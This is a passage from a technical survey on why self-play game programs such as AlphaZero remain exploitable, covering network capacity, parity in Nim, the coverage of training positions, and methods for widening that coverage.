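The guarantee also doesn't cover opponents who are not on the list. An opponent with enough memory to hold the whole mixture could simulate all 1.4 × 10¹¹ networks and look for the line of play that beats the largest share of them. The theorem does not limit how often it would succeed. A larger mixture covers that opponent, but not one that is larger still. So a fixed mixture can still have an opponent that is too big for it, although that opponent may need to be much bigger than any one network in the mixture.

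The theorem also guarantees only that a good mixture exists. In *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues later studied how hard it is to find one when a circuit computes the payoff for each pair of policies. Calculating the value of such a game exactly is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME. Near-optimal mixtures are easier to find, but the paper's method still needs a device that solves NP problems instantly.

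### A short list of hard positions

Lipton and Young's result also supports the capacity argument. In the earlier game of yes-or-no answers to a string of n zeros and ones, an opponent's policy is a choice of string, so there are 2ⁿ opponents. For n = 35 and e = 0.05, a mixture of fewer than 5,000 networks is enough. If v is above 0.55, then for every string more than half of the networks in the mixture answer correctly, so a single larger network that takes their majority vote is right on every string.

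Now suppose the smallest perfect circuit is far larger than such a majority vote would be. Then v cannot be much above one half, and some selection of strings must be hard for every circuit of the given size. Lipton and Young show that this selection can be short. For large enough n, if s is at most 1/(27n) of the size of the smallest perfect circuit, there is a list of 9s strings on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth wrong. They call this list, which may repeat strings, an anti-checker. Sizes are in bits.

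At two bits per point, a Go board takes 722 bits. If the theorem already applies at that length, and the smallest perfect judge of Go positions is more than about 20,000 times larger than a network of 3.2 × 10⁹ bits, then there would be a list of 29 billion entries on which every network of that size misjudges at least one in six. The list is tiny compared with the 10¹⁷⁰ possible boards. A network that is much too small therefore cannot confine all its mistakes to a few scattered positions.

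The capacity argument is still incomplete because nobody knows whether today's networks are too small by such a factor, the theorem gives no practical way to find the list, and an opponent may be unable to reach the positions on it.

### Network size and perfect play in Hex and Connect Four

In games small enough to have perfect programs, experiments can test how large a network has to be. Jones did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from three-by-three to nine-by-nine and compared them with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to that size.

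The computation needed to match perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. Going from eight-by-eight to nine-by-nine adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either color, so the number of possible boards grows by a factor of 3¹⁷, or about 129 million. Training computation therefore grew far more slowly than the number of positions. On the nine-by-nine board, which has up to 4 × 10³⁸ arrangements of stones, a network with about 500,000 parameters was enough, and the fastest training run took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

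If the sevenfold growth continued, a 19-by-19 board would need about 280 million times as much computation as a nine-by-nine board, while the number of arrangements would grow by a factor of about 10¹³³. This extrapolation goes well beyond the range Jones tested, and Hex has much simpler rules than Go. Still, it suggests that counting positions is a poor way to predict what a network needs.

This evidence is weakest in what it counts as "perfect" play. Jones's best networks played 128 games against MoHex and came out level. Two perfect players would also come out level if each took both colors equally often, because the first player would win every game. But 128 games against one opponent cannot exclude rare mistakes. A network with a fault that lost it one game in a hundred would still have more than a one-in-four chance of playing 128 games without losing any to that fault. MoHex was also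 playing sound moves and not trying to steer the game towards the network's weak spots, which an adversary would do.

Neumann and Gros ran a similar study on Connect Four and Pentago, this time varying the size of the network and training each one for the same large number of steps. They used plain layered networks with between 4 and 256 units per layer and measured strength with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a difference of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with nearly the same slope in both games. A network with twice as many parameters as its opponent took about 65% of the points.

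In Connect Four, the line flattened only when the networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver, which corresponds to scoring about 48.6% against it. Judging by their layer sizes, the largest networks had on the order of 200,000 parameters. In Pentago, the line flattened near the level of a strong benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves for the first half of the game.

A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), treats the results on Hex, Connect Four and Pentago as one pattern, in which strength grows as a power of the resources used. Neumann and Gros also compared AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with their curve and found that both fell well below it. If the curve applied to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training computation. They warn that it may not apply, since those games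 are much larger and the programs used a different type of network.

In match play, then, capacity stopped being the limit at network sizes far smaller than the number of positions. But Neumann and Gros also generated Connect Four positions by playing random moves, and compared the networks' value estimates with the perfect solver's win, draw or loss labels. On this test, larger networks were barely more accurate than small ones, and beyond a certain size they got worse. The networks' move probabilities improved with size but stayed far from the solver's.

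The test of moves is too strict for measuring exploitability, because the solver counts any win slower than the fastest as a mistake. The test of values does not have this problem. Networks that nearly matched a perfect player from the opening position were still often wrong about who was winning in positions from random games. Such positions seldom arose in the matches that produced the networks' high ratings, and a match against a perfect solver does not measure what an opponent could gain by creating them on purpose.

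Neumann and Gros tried a third game, Oware, in which players move seeds between pits. Strength again rose with size for small and medium networks, but the largest networks were weaker than some of the smaller ones. Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since a larger network of the same type can represent every policy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspect that the cause was the input, which gave the number of seeds in each pit as a whole number instead of as zeros and ones. They had seen large networks fail on another small problem with non-binary input, and those networks trained well once a new version had to beat the old one before it could take over generating the training games.

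## Nim: a short winning rule that networks fail to learn

In Oware, some large networks played worse than smaller ones that they could have copied exactly. The difference between what a network can represent and what training finds is easier to see in Nim, because perfect play follows a rule of a few lines, which anyone can use to check every move a program makes.

### The nim-sum

Charles Bouton published the rule in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, which is the result of writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. Each digit of the nim-sum is 1 if its column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The player to move can force a win exactly when the nim-sum is not zero.

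Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The player to move wins by making every column even. The leftmost odd column is the eights, and only the heap of 9 has a one there. Flipping that heap's digits in the three odd columns turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9.

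A player who has left a nim-sum of zero can do so again on every later turn. The opponent must change one heap, which makes at least one column odd. The player then finds a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flips its digits in the odd columns. This always makes the heap smaller, because the digit that drops from 1 to 0 stands for more than all the digits to its right combined. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so only this player can take the last counter.

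Each column depends only on whether it has an odd or an even number of ones. Mathematicians call this property parity.

### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim and trained it on three boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest added another of 13. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The input encoded each counter as 1 and each removed counter as 0, with a −1 between heaps. The program ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on the board.

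To measure champion play, they rated each new version of the program against all its earlier versions. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six, and with seven it stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training. To measure expert play, they compared the network's answers with the nim-sum. The table shows how often the value network correctly classified positions as won or lost. The last column, derived from the nim-sum, gives the share of all positions that are won for the player to move.

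| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Positions that are won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The 90% score for five heaps is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because a network that called every position a win would score the same. With seven heaps, the network did no better than chance. Self-play training did not push it toward calling every position a win, because the players alternate, so about half the positions in any game are labelled as losses, whatever their true value.

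The policy network also got worse with more heaps. With five heaps, it gave the winning opening, taking the whole heap of 9, a probability of 97.9%. With seven heaps there are three winning openings, but the network spread its probability almost evenly over all 49 legal moves and valued the resulting positions near zero. Zhou and Riis report that even a search of more than 4 million simulations found no winning opening. An opponent who knows the nim-sum would therefore beat this program every time, whoever moved first.

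Even the five-heap program missed the winning move in the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. That move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. Although the value network correctly rated taking eight as almost certainly losing, the search never settled on taking seven. The reported percentages imply that it tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million. The search rated the leading alternatives as probable losses, so it would have returned to the winning move if that move's first result had been good. The value network had therefore probably misjudged the position after taking seven.

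Search did correct a mistake on the six-heap board, with heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10. The four moves the network ranked highest all lost, but after 65,536 simulations, about a thousand times the number used per move in training, the search ranked the winning move highest. That move takes the whole heap of 10.

### Separating parity from self-play

These failures could come from self-play rather than from parity, so Zhou and Riis ran two controlled tests on the five-heap board. In one, they replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for each position and left the rest of the training unchanged. The table learned the right move in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Parity is no harder for a table than any other rule, because a table learns each position separately.

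The other test used the same network on a modified game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player with nothing left to take loses, so the best policy is to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds of training.

The network probably didn't fail on five heaps because it lacked capacity. The LSTM has at least 4 × 128 × 128 = 65,536 weights, or about 2 million bits at 32 bits each. Storing one of 25 moves for each of the 3,840 positions takes 19,200 bits, less than a hundredth of that.

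The table test is good evidence that the network, not the self-play method, was the main obstacle on this board. The changed game is weaker evidence that parity was the reason, because its best policy is the same in every position and would be easier to learn than almost any alternative. Neither test covers seven heaps, where the failure was worst. Zhou and Riis also used only one type of network, and they say designs that ignore the order of the heaps might do better. They describe their aim as diagnosing the difficulty, not proving that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim.

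### Why parity gives training no foothold

Suppose someone writes down 20 random digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and covers one of them. The 19 visible digits give no information about whether the total is odd or even. By contrast, if part of a chess or Go board is covered, a player who is far ahead on the visible part will probably win.

Self-play depends on partial information about which positions are winning. In chess, for example, a network may discover early in training that having more pieces goes with winning. This crude clue makes the search slightly better, which produces slightly better training targets. In Nim, a network that accounts for most of the counters may do no better than one that ignores them all, so there is no small improvement to build on.

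Small boards contain some clues to who can win. With five heaps, only the largest can have a one in the eights column, so the player to move can always win when that heap has 8 or 9 objects. With seven heaps, three can reach 8, so the clue depends on whether the number of heaps with 8 or more objects is odd or even.

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved a theorem that makes this precise. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises it. For strings of n digits there are 2ⁿ parity rules, one for each choice of which digits count. Training uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The part of the gradient that depends on the rule is a correlation between the rule's answers and a function fixed by the current weights.

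Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A function's squared correlations with all these rules therefore add up to at most a constant. There are 2ⁿ parity rules on n digits, so the average squared correlation is at most that constant divided by 2ⁿ. With 30 digits, 2ⁿ is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever digits the rule uses. In experiments, a layered network trained on 30-digit strings did no better than guessing.

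The theorem assumes that all strings are equally likely, and training can succeed when they are not. Suppose each of 100 digits is independently a 1 with probability 1%. Any 99 of the digits contain an even number of ones about 57% of the time, so knowing that the remaining digit is a 1 makes an odd total more likely than not. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that networks benefit from training on such sparse strings before moving on to the full mixture of sparse and uniformly random strings.

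Self-play in Nim produces some sparse examples by itself, because the board empties as each game goes on. But it also produces wrong labels, because the program marks every position the winner faced as a win, including positions that were lost until the opponent blundered. In the first games, when both sides move almost at random, the labels have little to do with perfect play.

In their 2023 experiments, Zhou and Riis trained LSTMs to compute parity on strings of 20 to 100 digits, mixing sparse and dense examples, with ten runs for each length. Longer strings led to more failures even when every label was correct. At 100 digits, the network failed to learn parity once more than about 5% of the labels were wrong. Based on the difficulty of parity alone, Zhou and Riis had expected that their Nim program might cope with more than 50 heaps. It struggled with well under ten, so self-play apparently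 makes the problem considerably harder.

### A parity problem in chess

Parity problems also arise in chess, especially in endgames where having to move is a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero on a position in which whoever moves on the right side of the board loses. The pawns on the left side behave like Nim heaps of 3 and 2, except that a player may take only one or two counters at a time. White wins by pushing the c-pawn one square and loses with any other move. The push corresponds to taking one counter from the heap of 3, which leaves two equal heaps.

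Leela's policy network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing move with the a-pawn and only 20.7% to the winning move. But its value network put White's winning chances at 90.3% after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, so the search switched to the winning move after examining about three positions.

Search also corrected the network's mistake in a chess position unrelated to parity, where a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in two moves. The policy network gave 61% to a knight move and 16% to the sacrifice, but the search found the checkmate after examining 15 positions. In both cases, looking a few moves ahead was enough to reveal the mistake. On the seven-heap Nim board, the result is many more moves away, and the value network doesn't help the search reach it.

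### What shallow networks cannot represent

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2026) proves that some networks cannot represent perfect play in Nim, however they are trained. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows at most polynomially with the size of the board. Each unit receives zeros and ones, may invert some of them, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. All weights and thresholds come from the list 0, 1/D, 2/D, ..., W/D, where W and D stay the same as the board grows.

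Every non-zero weight is at least 1/D and no threshold is above W/D, so W active inputs with non-zero weights are always enough to switch a unit on. The unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when some group of at most W active inputs has weights that add up to at least the threshold. A circuit can check each such group with an AND gate and combine the results with an OR gate. With W = 3, the number of groups grows only as the cube of the number of inputs, and 1,000 inputs give at most about 167 million groups.

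The whole network thus becomes a circuit with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that such circuits, known as AC⁰, cannot compute parity for strings of every length. Perfect play in Nim requires computing parity, as the earlier positions with one heap of 2 and many single counters show. So no family of networks in this model finds the winning move on boards of every size.

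Ordinary networks are not bound by the theorem, because their thresholds can grow with the number of inputs. Take n units, where unit k outputs 1 if at least k of the n digits are ones, and add the outputs with alternating signs:

U₁ − U₂ + U₃ − U₄ + ...

If the string contains three ones, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if it contains four, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. A single layer of 100 units therefore computes the parity of 100 digits exactly.

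The theorem also doesn't explain why the Nim programs failed. It concerns boards that grow without limit and gives no minimum size for a network on seven heaps, and it doesn't apply to an LSTM, which takes more steps to read a longer board and could keep a running total. Riis states that the theorem does not settle what networks can learn in practice.

### Three ways round the limit

Riis also shows how shallow networks can play Nim if they have more information or more time. One way is to show the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose the previous heaps were 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, 5 and 4 differ only in the ones column, so the player needs a move that changes only that column. Reducing the 3 to 2 does this and leaves 2, 4 and 6, which again have a nim-sum of zero. The network never has to compute the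 nim-sum of the whole board. However, this works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so it does not help the player find a first winning move.

Riis tested this on boards of 20 heaps with up to 15 counters each, using a million examples labelled with the correct moves. A network given only the current position chose a winning move in about 8% of test positions, compared with 6.7% for guessing uniformly among the 15 possible non-zero nim-sums. When also given the previous position, the network reached 53.8% after 23 passes through the training data, 98.9% after 67 and 99.998% after 178. After 23 passes, all but two of its 46,206 wrong moves were wrong only in the ones column, so even with the previous position it was slowest to learn a column's parity.

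Another way is to give the network several policy heads, separate outputs that each define a way of playing. The program plays the game out to the end, with both sides following the same head, and records who wins. If a head always takes one counter, the playout has as many moves as there are counters, so the first player wins exactly when that number is odd. This gives the ones column of the nim-sum. Other heads take 2, 4 or 8 counters at a time where possible, and their results give the remaining columns. Each head only has to choose simple moves, because the counting is done by playing the game out.

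Riis trained four heads to imitate these policies and tested them on 2,000 positions, half won and half lost. One head classified 76.8% correctly, close to the 76.7% that theory predicts for the ones column alone. All four together classified every position correctly, although two of the heads produced their intended result only about 74% of the time. The test was therefore easier than computing the full nim-sum, which a player needs to choose a move.

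The remaining option is a recurrent network that reads one heap at a time and keeps a running nim-sum. Riis proved that a small, simple update is enough, but did not train such a network. The LSTM in the self-play experiments had this kind of step-by-step memory but did not learn the rule in training.

The experiments with two positions and with several heads were each run only once, and the network did not have to discover the method itself in either. In the first it learned from examples labelled with winning moves, and in the second it copied policies that Riis had designed to reveal the nim-sum. The experiments show that gradient training can find a solution when the input and labels are suitable, but nobody has yet shown that self-play finds such a solution from wins and losses alone.

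### How far Nim resembles Go

Nim undermines the capacity argument's claim that a network must have too few parameters for perfect play if a game has too many positions. A network can have far more capacity than perfect play requires and still miss winning moves, and adding parameters would not obviously help. Opponents can still exploit such programs, as the argument predicts, because they can take advantage of a mistake whether it comes from the network's size or its training.

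Self-play training suits Go much better than Nim. Part of a Go board usually gives evidence about who is winning, so self-play improves from the start and produces programs that beat every human. The seven-heap Nim program would lose to anyone who had learned the winning rule. If Go resembled Nim throughout, AlphaZero's method would have failed there too.

Some parts of Go depend on exact counting. In a capturing race, two groups of stones surround each other, and the first to run out of adjacent empty points is captured. One extra point can reverse the result while the rest of the board looks the same. Search can usually resolve these races because they are short, and a network can learn from the many simple ones in ordinary games. Nim gives a reason to expect mistakes in long or unusual races, but it can't show how common those races are in Go or whether an opponent can create them.

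## The coverage argument: training on positions the agent itself reaches

The coverage argument concerns positions that a network could learn but that rarely appear in its training games. It therefore doesn't explain why the seven-heap Nim program never learned how to open, since every training game began from the same position. The argument has three premises. First, self-play trains a network mainly on positions that the program itself reaches. Second, training lowers the average error over those positions, so large errors can remain in rare ones. Third, an opponent can steer the game into those rare positions. If all three hold, the program is exploitable whatever the size of its network.

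### How an average hides a losing position

Suppose a program plays a huge number of games against itself, and someone picks one position at random from all of them. Write d(s) for the probability of picking position s. This is the distribution of positions that self-play visits. If ℓ(s) is the network's error in position s, training pushes down the average

L = sum over all s of d(s) · ℓ(s)

A position that never comes up has d(s) = 0 and adds nothing to L, however badly the network misjudges it.

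Suppose a pattern on the Go board appears in one self-play position per million, and the network always misjudges it. If each misjudged position counts as an error of 1 and every other position as 0, the pattern adds one millionth to the average loss. With AlphaZero's squared error, mistaking a certain loss for a certain win gives an error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, so the pattern adds four millionths. Nobody watching the training curve would notice either increase. If a game lasts 250 moves, the pattern appears in at most one game in 4,000, so a 100-game match against an ordinary opponent has at most a 2.5% chance of including it.

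An opponent who can create the pattern in every game and win from it will win every game. The program's exploitability is then 1, the maximum, even though the pattern still adds only a millionth to its training loss.

The two numbers differ because the opponent makes the pattern appear more often. If the pattern stays on the board for 100 of the 250 positions in each game, its share of positions rises from 0.000001 to 0.4, and the average error rises by the same factor of 400,000, from 0.000001 to 0.4. In general, the average error against a new opponent can be as large as the self-play average multiplied by the largest factor by which that opponent raises the frequency of any position.

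The opponent can exploit the program even if its trick works only some of the time. Suppose it plays as the program would until it gets a chance to create the pattern, which happens in a share r of games. It wins those games and breaks even on average in the others, because both sides play the same way. Its average gain is r per game, so a trick that works in 5% of games gives an exploitability of at least 0.05.

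Rarity alone may not keep the network wrong. A training run of 20 million games would contain 5 billion positions, including about 5,000 examples of the pattern, and a network can learn a lot from 5,000 correct examples. But self-play may label them incorrectly. Suppose a black group in the pattern is doomed, but neither copy of the program finds the capture. White never tries it, Black wins, and the game goes into the training data as evidence that Black was ahead. The network predicted this result, so its measured error is close to zero.

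### Visit frequencies follow a power law

Neumann and Gros measured the distribution of visited positions in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, counted how often each position came up, and ranked the positions from most to least frequent. The frequency of the position with rank n was roughly proportional to

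1 / n^α

with α between 0.75 and 1.05, depending on the game. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law.

The branching of the game tree explains most of this. Suppose both players choose at random among b moves each turn and no two lines of play lead to the same position. Then there are b^t equally likely positions after t moves, and each occurs in one game out of b^t. With seven moves per turn, that is one game in 49 after two moves and one in 16,807 after five. These positions also rank at about b^t when all positions are ordered from most to least frequent, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank. Neumann and Gros found a similar curve when they played random moves under the real rules, and earlier researchers had found one in the openings of human chess and Go games.

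If visits follow a power law with α = 1 across a billion different positions, the thousand most frequent positions receive about 35% of all visits. But about 47% of visits go to positions that each receive fewer than one in a million visits. In the experiments, most distinct positions came up only once, so a network that learned each position separately would learn almost nothing from such data. It has to learn from similar positions instead, and the danger is therefore in rare kinds of position, which have few similar examples in the training data.

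In Connect Four, the value network's error rose steadily as positions became rarer, whether measured against the results of the agents' own games or against the correct values from a perfect solver. The solver needed far less time for the rare positions, because most of them occur late in the game and have fewer continuations. The networks were therefore least accurate on the positions that were easiest to solve by search. This fits the idea that networks learn frequent positions first but doesn't prove it, because the solver's time measures the number of continuations, and a position with few continuations can still be hard to judge without search.

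Larger networks had clearly lower error against the solver's values on positions from training games. But in their earlier study, Neumann and Gros tested Connect Four networks on positions produced by random moves and found that size hardly helped. The two results suggest that extra parameters mostly improve the network on the kinds of positions it reaches in training.

Match play covers even fewer positions than training. In AlphaZero-style programs, a setting called temperature controls how often the program chooses a move other than the one its search prefers. At the lowest temperatures Neumann and Gros studied, a small group of frequently repeated games supplied 75–90% of all positions. A long match between two such programs may therefore test each on only a few lines of play.

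### Larger networks that got worse

Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks were weaker than some smaller ones in checkers, as they had been in Oware. Their later paper connects both reversals to the distribution of positions. In both games the pieces gradually leave the board, so games with very different openings end in the same few positions. With three seeds left in Oware, only 1,728 arrangements are possible. In Connect Four and Pentago, the most frequent positions are nearly all openings. In Oware, this is true only of about the hundred most frequent positions, and more than 80% of the positions beyond those are endings.

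The larger Oware networks were more accurate than the smaller ones on endings and less accurate on openings. In the largest network, the error on openings fell early in training, levelled off and then rose again, while the error on endings kept falling. Accuracy on openings matters more for playing strength, because a short search finds the right move in most endings without help from the network, but openings have too many continuations for that.

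Neumann and Gros suggest that the results of opening positions change as the program improves, while the results of endings stay the same. A large network that has fitted many endings may then be unable to relearn the openings. This is a hypothesis, and one of their tests counts against a simple version of it, because leaving all late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem. Still, the Oware results show that adding parameters does not always make up for an uneven distribution of positions.

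### Changing the distribution in chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues varied only how often a chess network saw each position in training. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in positions from a million human games, then trained a network with 9 million parameters to predict those evaluations. In one version, each distinct position was equally likely to come up in training, while in the other, positions came up as often as they had in the original games, so common openings appeared repeatedly.

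| Training positions drawn | Puzzles solved | Best move found in test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equally from all distinct positions | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| In proportion to their frequency in the games | 49.9% | 48.2% |

The comparison of best moves is biased toward equal sampling, because the test positions were sampled the same way. The puzzles are better evidence, since they are tactical positions from a separate collection and only 1.4% of them appeared in the training data. Because Stockfish supplied the labels in both versions, the difference must come from the sampling. But the data came from human games rather than self-play, and nobody measured whether either network was easier to exploit. The experiment's only evidence about exploitability is that a network trained mostly on common positions can be much weaker on uncommon ones.

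### What a fixed set of games must contain

In a stricter version of the problem, the learner gets a fixed collection of recorded games and can't play any more. With one player, it is enough for the recordings to cover the best policy. Cui and Du (2022) proved in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that with two players, covering both sides' equilibrium play is not enough.

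Their proof uses two tiny games. Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂ and wants a high payoff, while player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂ and wants a low one.

| Player 1's choice | Game 1: b₁ | Game 1: b₂ | Game 2: b₁ | Game 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is a₁ against b₁, with a value of 0.25. If player 1 switched to a₂, the payoff would fall to 0, and if player 2 switched to b₂, it would rise to 0.5. In game 2, the equilibrium is a₂ against b₂, with a value of 0.75. The games differ only in the payoff for a₂ against b₁.

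Suppose the recordings contain every combination except that one. They include the equilibrium of whichever game is being played, but they look exactly the same for both games, so the learner has to give the same answer in both. Let p be the probability of a₁ in that answer and q the probability of b₁. Measured against the value of each game, the players lose at least these amounts to a best response:

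- Game 1: player 1 loses 0.25(1 − p), and player 2 loses at least 0.25(1 − q).
- Game 2: player 1 loses at least 0.25p, and player 2 loses 0.25q.

These four amounts add up to 0.5 for every p and q. The total loss is therefore at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however many recordings there are. Choosing p = q = 1/2 gives exactly 0.25 in both.

The 0.25 is the sum of both players' losses. The learner can limit player 1's loss to 0.125, again by choosing at random with equal odds. Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players move in turns, as in Go. In that case, the missing entry is a reply that nobody has tried, and the value of a₂ depends on whether that reply refutes it.

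The recorded games have to show each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the opponent could do. Cui and Du call this unilateral concentration and prove that no weaker condition on the data is enough in every game. In Connect Four, the data would have to include the 342 million positions that Takizawa found can occur against a perfect player. Games between two perfect players would cover only a small part of these positions, so a perfect program's games against itself wouldn't be enough for another learner.

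When the recordings do meet this condition, Cui and Du's algorithm finds strategies whose total loss is at most about

√(C · S · A · B · H³ / n)

where S is the number of positions, A and B are the numbers of moves each player can choose from, H is the number of turns and n is the amount of data. C is the same kind of factor as the 400,000 in the Go example. It is the largest ratio between how often a situation comes up when one side deviates from the equilibrium and how often it appears in the recordings. If C is a million times larger, the learner needs a million times as much data for the same guarantee. The formula is for tables that learn each position separately, and with Go's number of positions it says nothing useful.

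Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, extended the theory to learners that generalise from one position to another, and found that the learner often needs less. In one of their examples, each player has three choices:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium is a₁ against b₁ if the row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one (the paper's text swaps these roles). Suppose half of the recordings show the equilibrium, and each of the four possible deviations by a single player appears in only one in a thousand. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound requires about 10 million recordings to get within 0.01 of the equilibrium, and the new bound requires about 20,000. The learner only needs to see each deviation often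 enough to rule it out, not to measure exactly how bad it is.

This helps only when the deviations are clearly bad. In the worst case, Zhang and colleagues' condition is the same as Cui and Du's. Their guarantee also assumes that the learner's function class contains nearly correct values for every policy it has to consider, an assumption nobody can check for a Go network.

### Self-play collects new games

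A self-play program can add new games to its training data, so in Cui and Du's example it could try a₂ against b₁ and see what happens. If one copy of the program finds a move that beats the other, that move appears in later games and training corrects the mistake. This is the best reply to the coverage argument and a large part of why self-play works so well.

One weakness of the reply is that learning against the current opponent can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds that agents trained this way may forget how to beat their own earlier versions. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) cite a proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium if each learner eventually finds a best response,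 but they note that a network may never find one because it can get stuck on a mediocre policy or be unable to represent a better one.

The other weakness is that the program has to try a damaging move in training before it can learn to answer it. AlphaZero-style programs add random noise to the search and sometimes sample moves instead of always playing their top choice. But a trap may need several unusual moves in a row. If it takes five, and the program plays each one 1% of the time, the whole sequence comes up once in 10 billion games. It would probably never happen in 20 million training games, while an adversary that has learned the trap plays it every time.

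### Starting games from other positions

If some positions are too hard to reach by chance, training games can start from them. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how KataGo already does this, starting some self-play games after a few random moves by the policy network and others from slightly altered positions from past games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) introduces Go-Exploit, a method in which the program keeps an archive of positions it has played or examined in its search and starts many new games from them.

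Tsai and colleagues choose starting positions that the program seems to have misjudged. For each position in a finished game, they compute the "regret", the average squared difference between the final result and the search's evaluations from that point on. The program starts more games from positions with high regret until the regret falls. In 9x9 Go, 10x10 Othello and 11x11 Hex, this method beat ordinary AlphaZero training by an average of 77 Elo points, or a score of about 61% against it. When they used it to continue training a strong 9x9 Go program that had nearly stopped improving, the program's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary training and Go-Exploit did not improve that program.

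These are gains in ordinary playing strength, and Tsai and colleagues' main results don't include any test against an opponent trained to exploit the program. Their method can also miss errors where the coverage argument is strongest. If both copies of the program wrongly evaluate a position as winning for Black, and Black then wins because White misses the refutation, the result matches the evaluations. The regret is then close to zero, so nothing prompts the program to return to that position.

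Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, measured exploitability in small games, such as a toy form of poker, that they modified so players had to steer through a grid to carry out each decision. This greatly increased the number of positions but still allowed exploitability to be calculated exactly. In games where exploration was much harder, self-play with the same amount of computation produced less exploitable strategies when some games started from recorded positions than when every game started from the beginning. The recordings were artificial and covered the important situations well, whereas recordings of good human games might not contain the strange positions that an adversary looks for.

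In games with hidden cards, changing the starting positions can also teach the wrong strategy. If the recorded players bet only when they had strong cards, a program that starts from positions in their games learns to fold whenever the opponent bets, and it then loses to bluffs in the real game. Lanier and colleagues reduced this problem by telling the network whether each game had started normally. Chess and Go don't have this problem because the right move in a position doesn't depend on how often that position comes up.

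### Past selves, leagues and populations

Giving the program more varied opponents can also widen coverage. In fictitious self-play, the program plays against a uniform mixture of all its earlier versions, so a policy that beats only the latest one doesn't score well. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out, this wastes many games on opponents that are far too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses harder opponents more often. For example, if it weights each opponent by the program's chance of losing, a program that beats three old versions 90%, 50% and 10% of the time plays them in about 7%, 33% and 60% of its games.

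DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, trained in a league with different kinds of agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes main agents that play against themselves and earlier versions of all agents, main exploiters that train only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters that look for weaknesses in the whole league. The exploiters should reach positions that the main agents would never reach by themselves.

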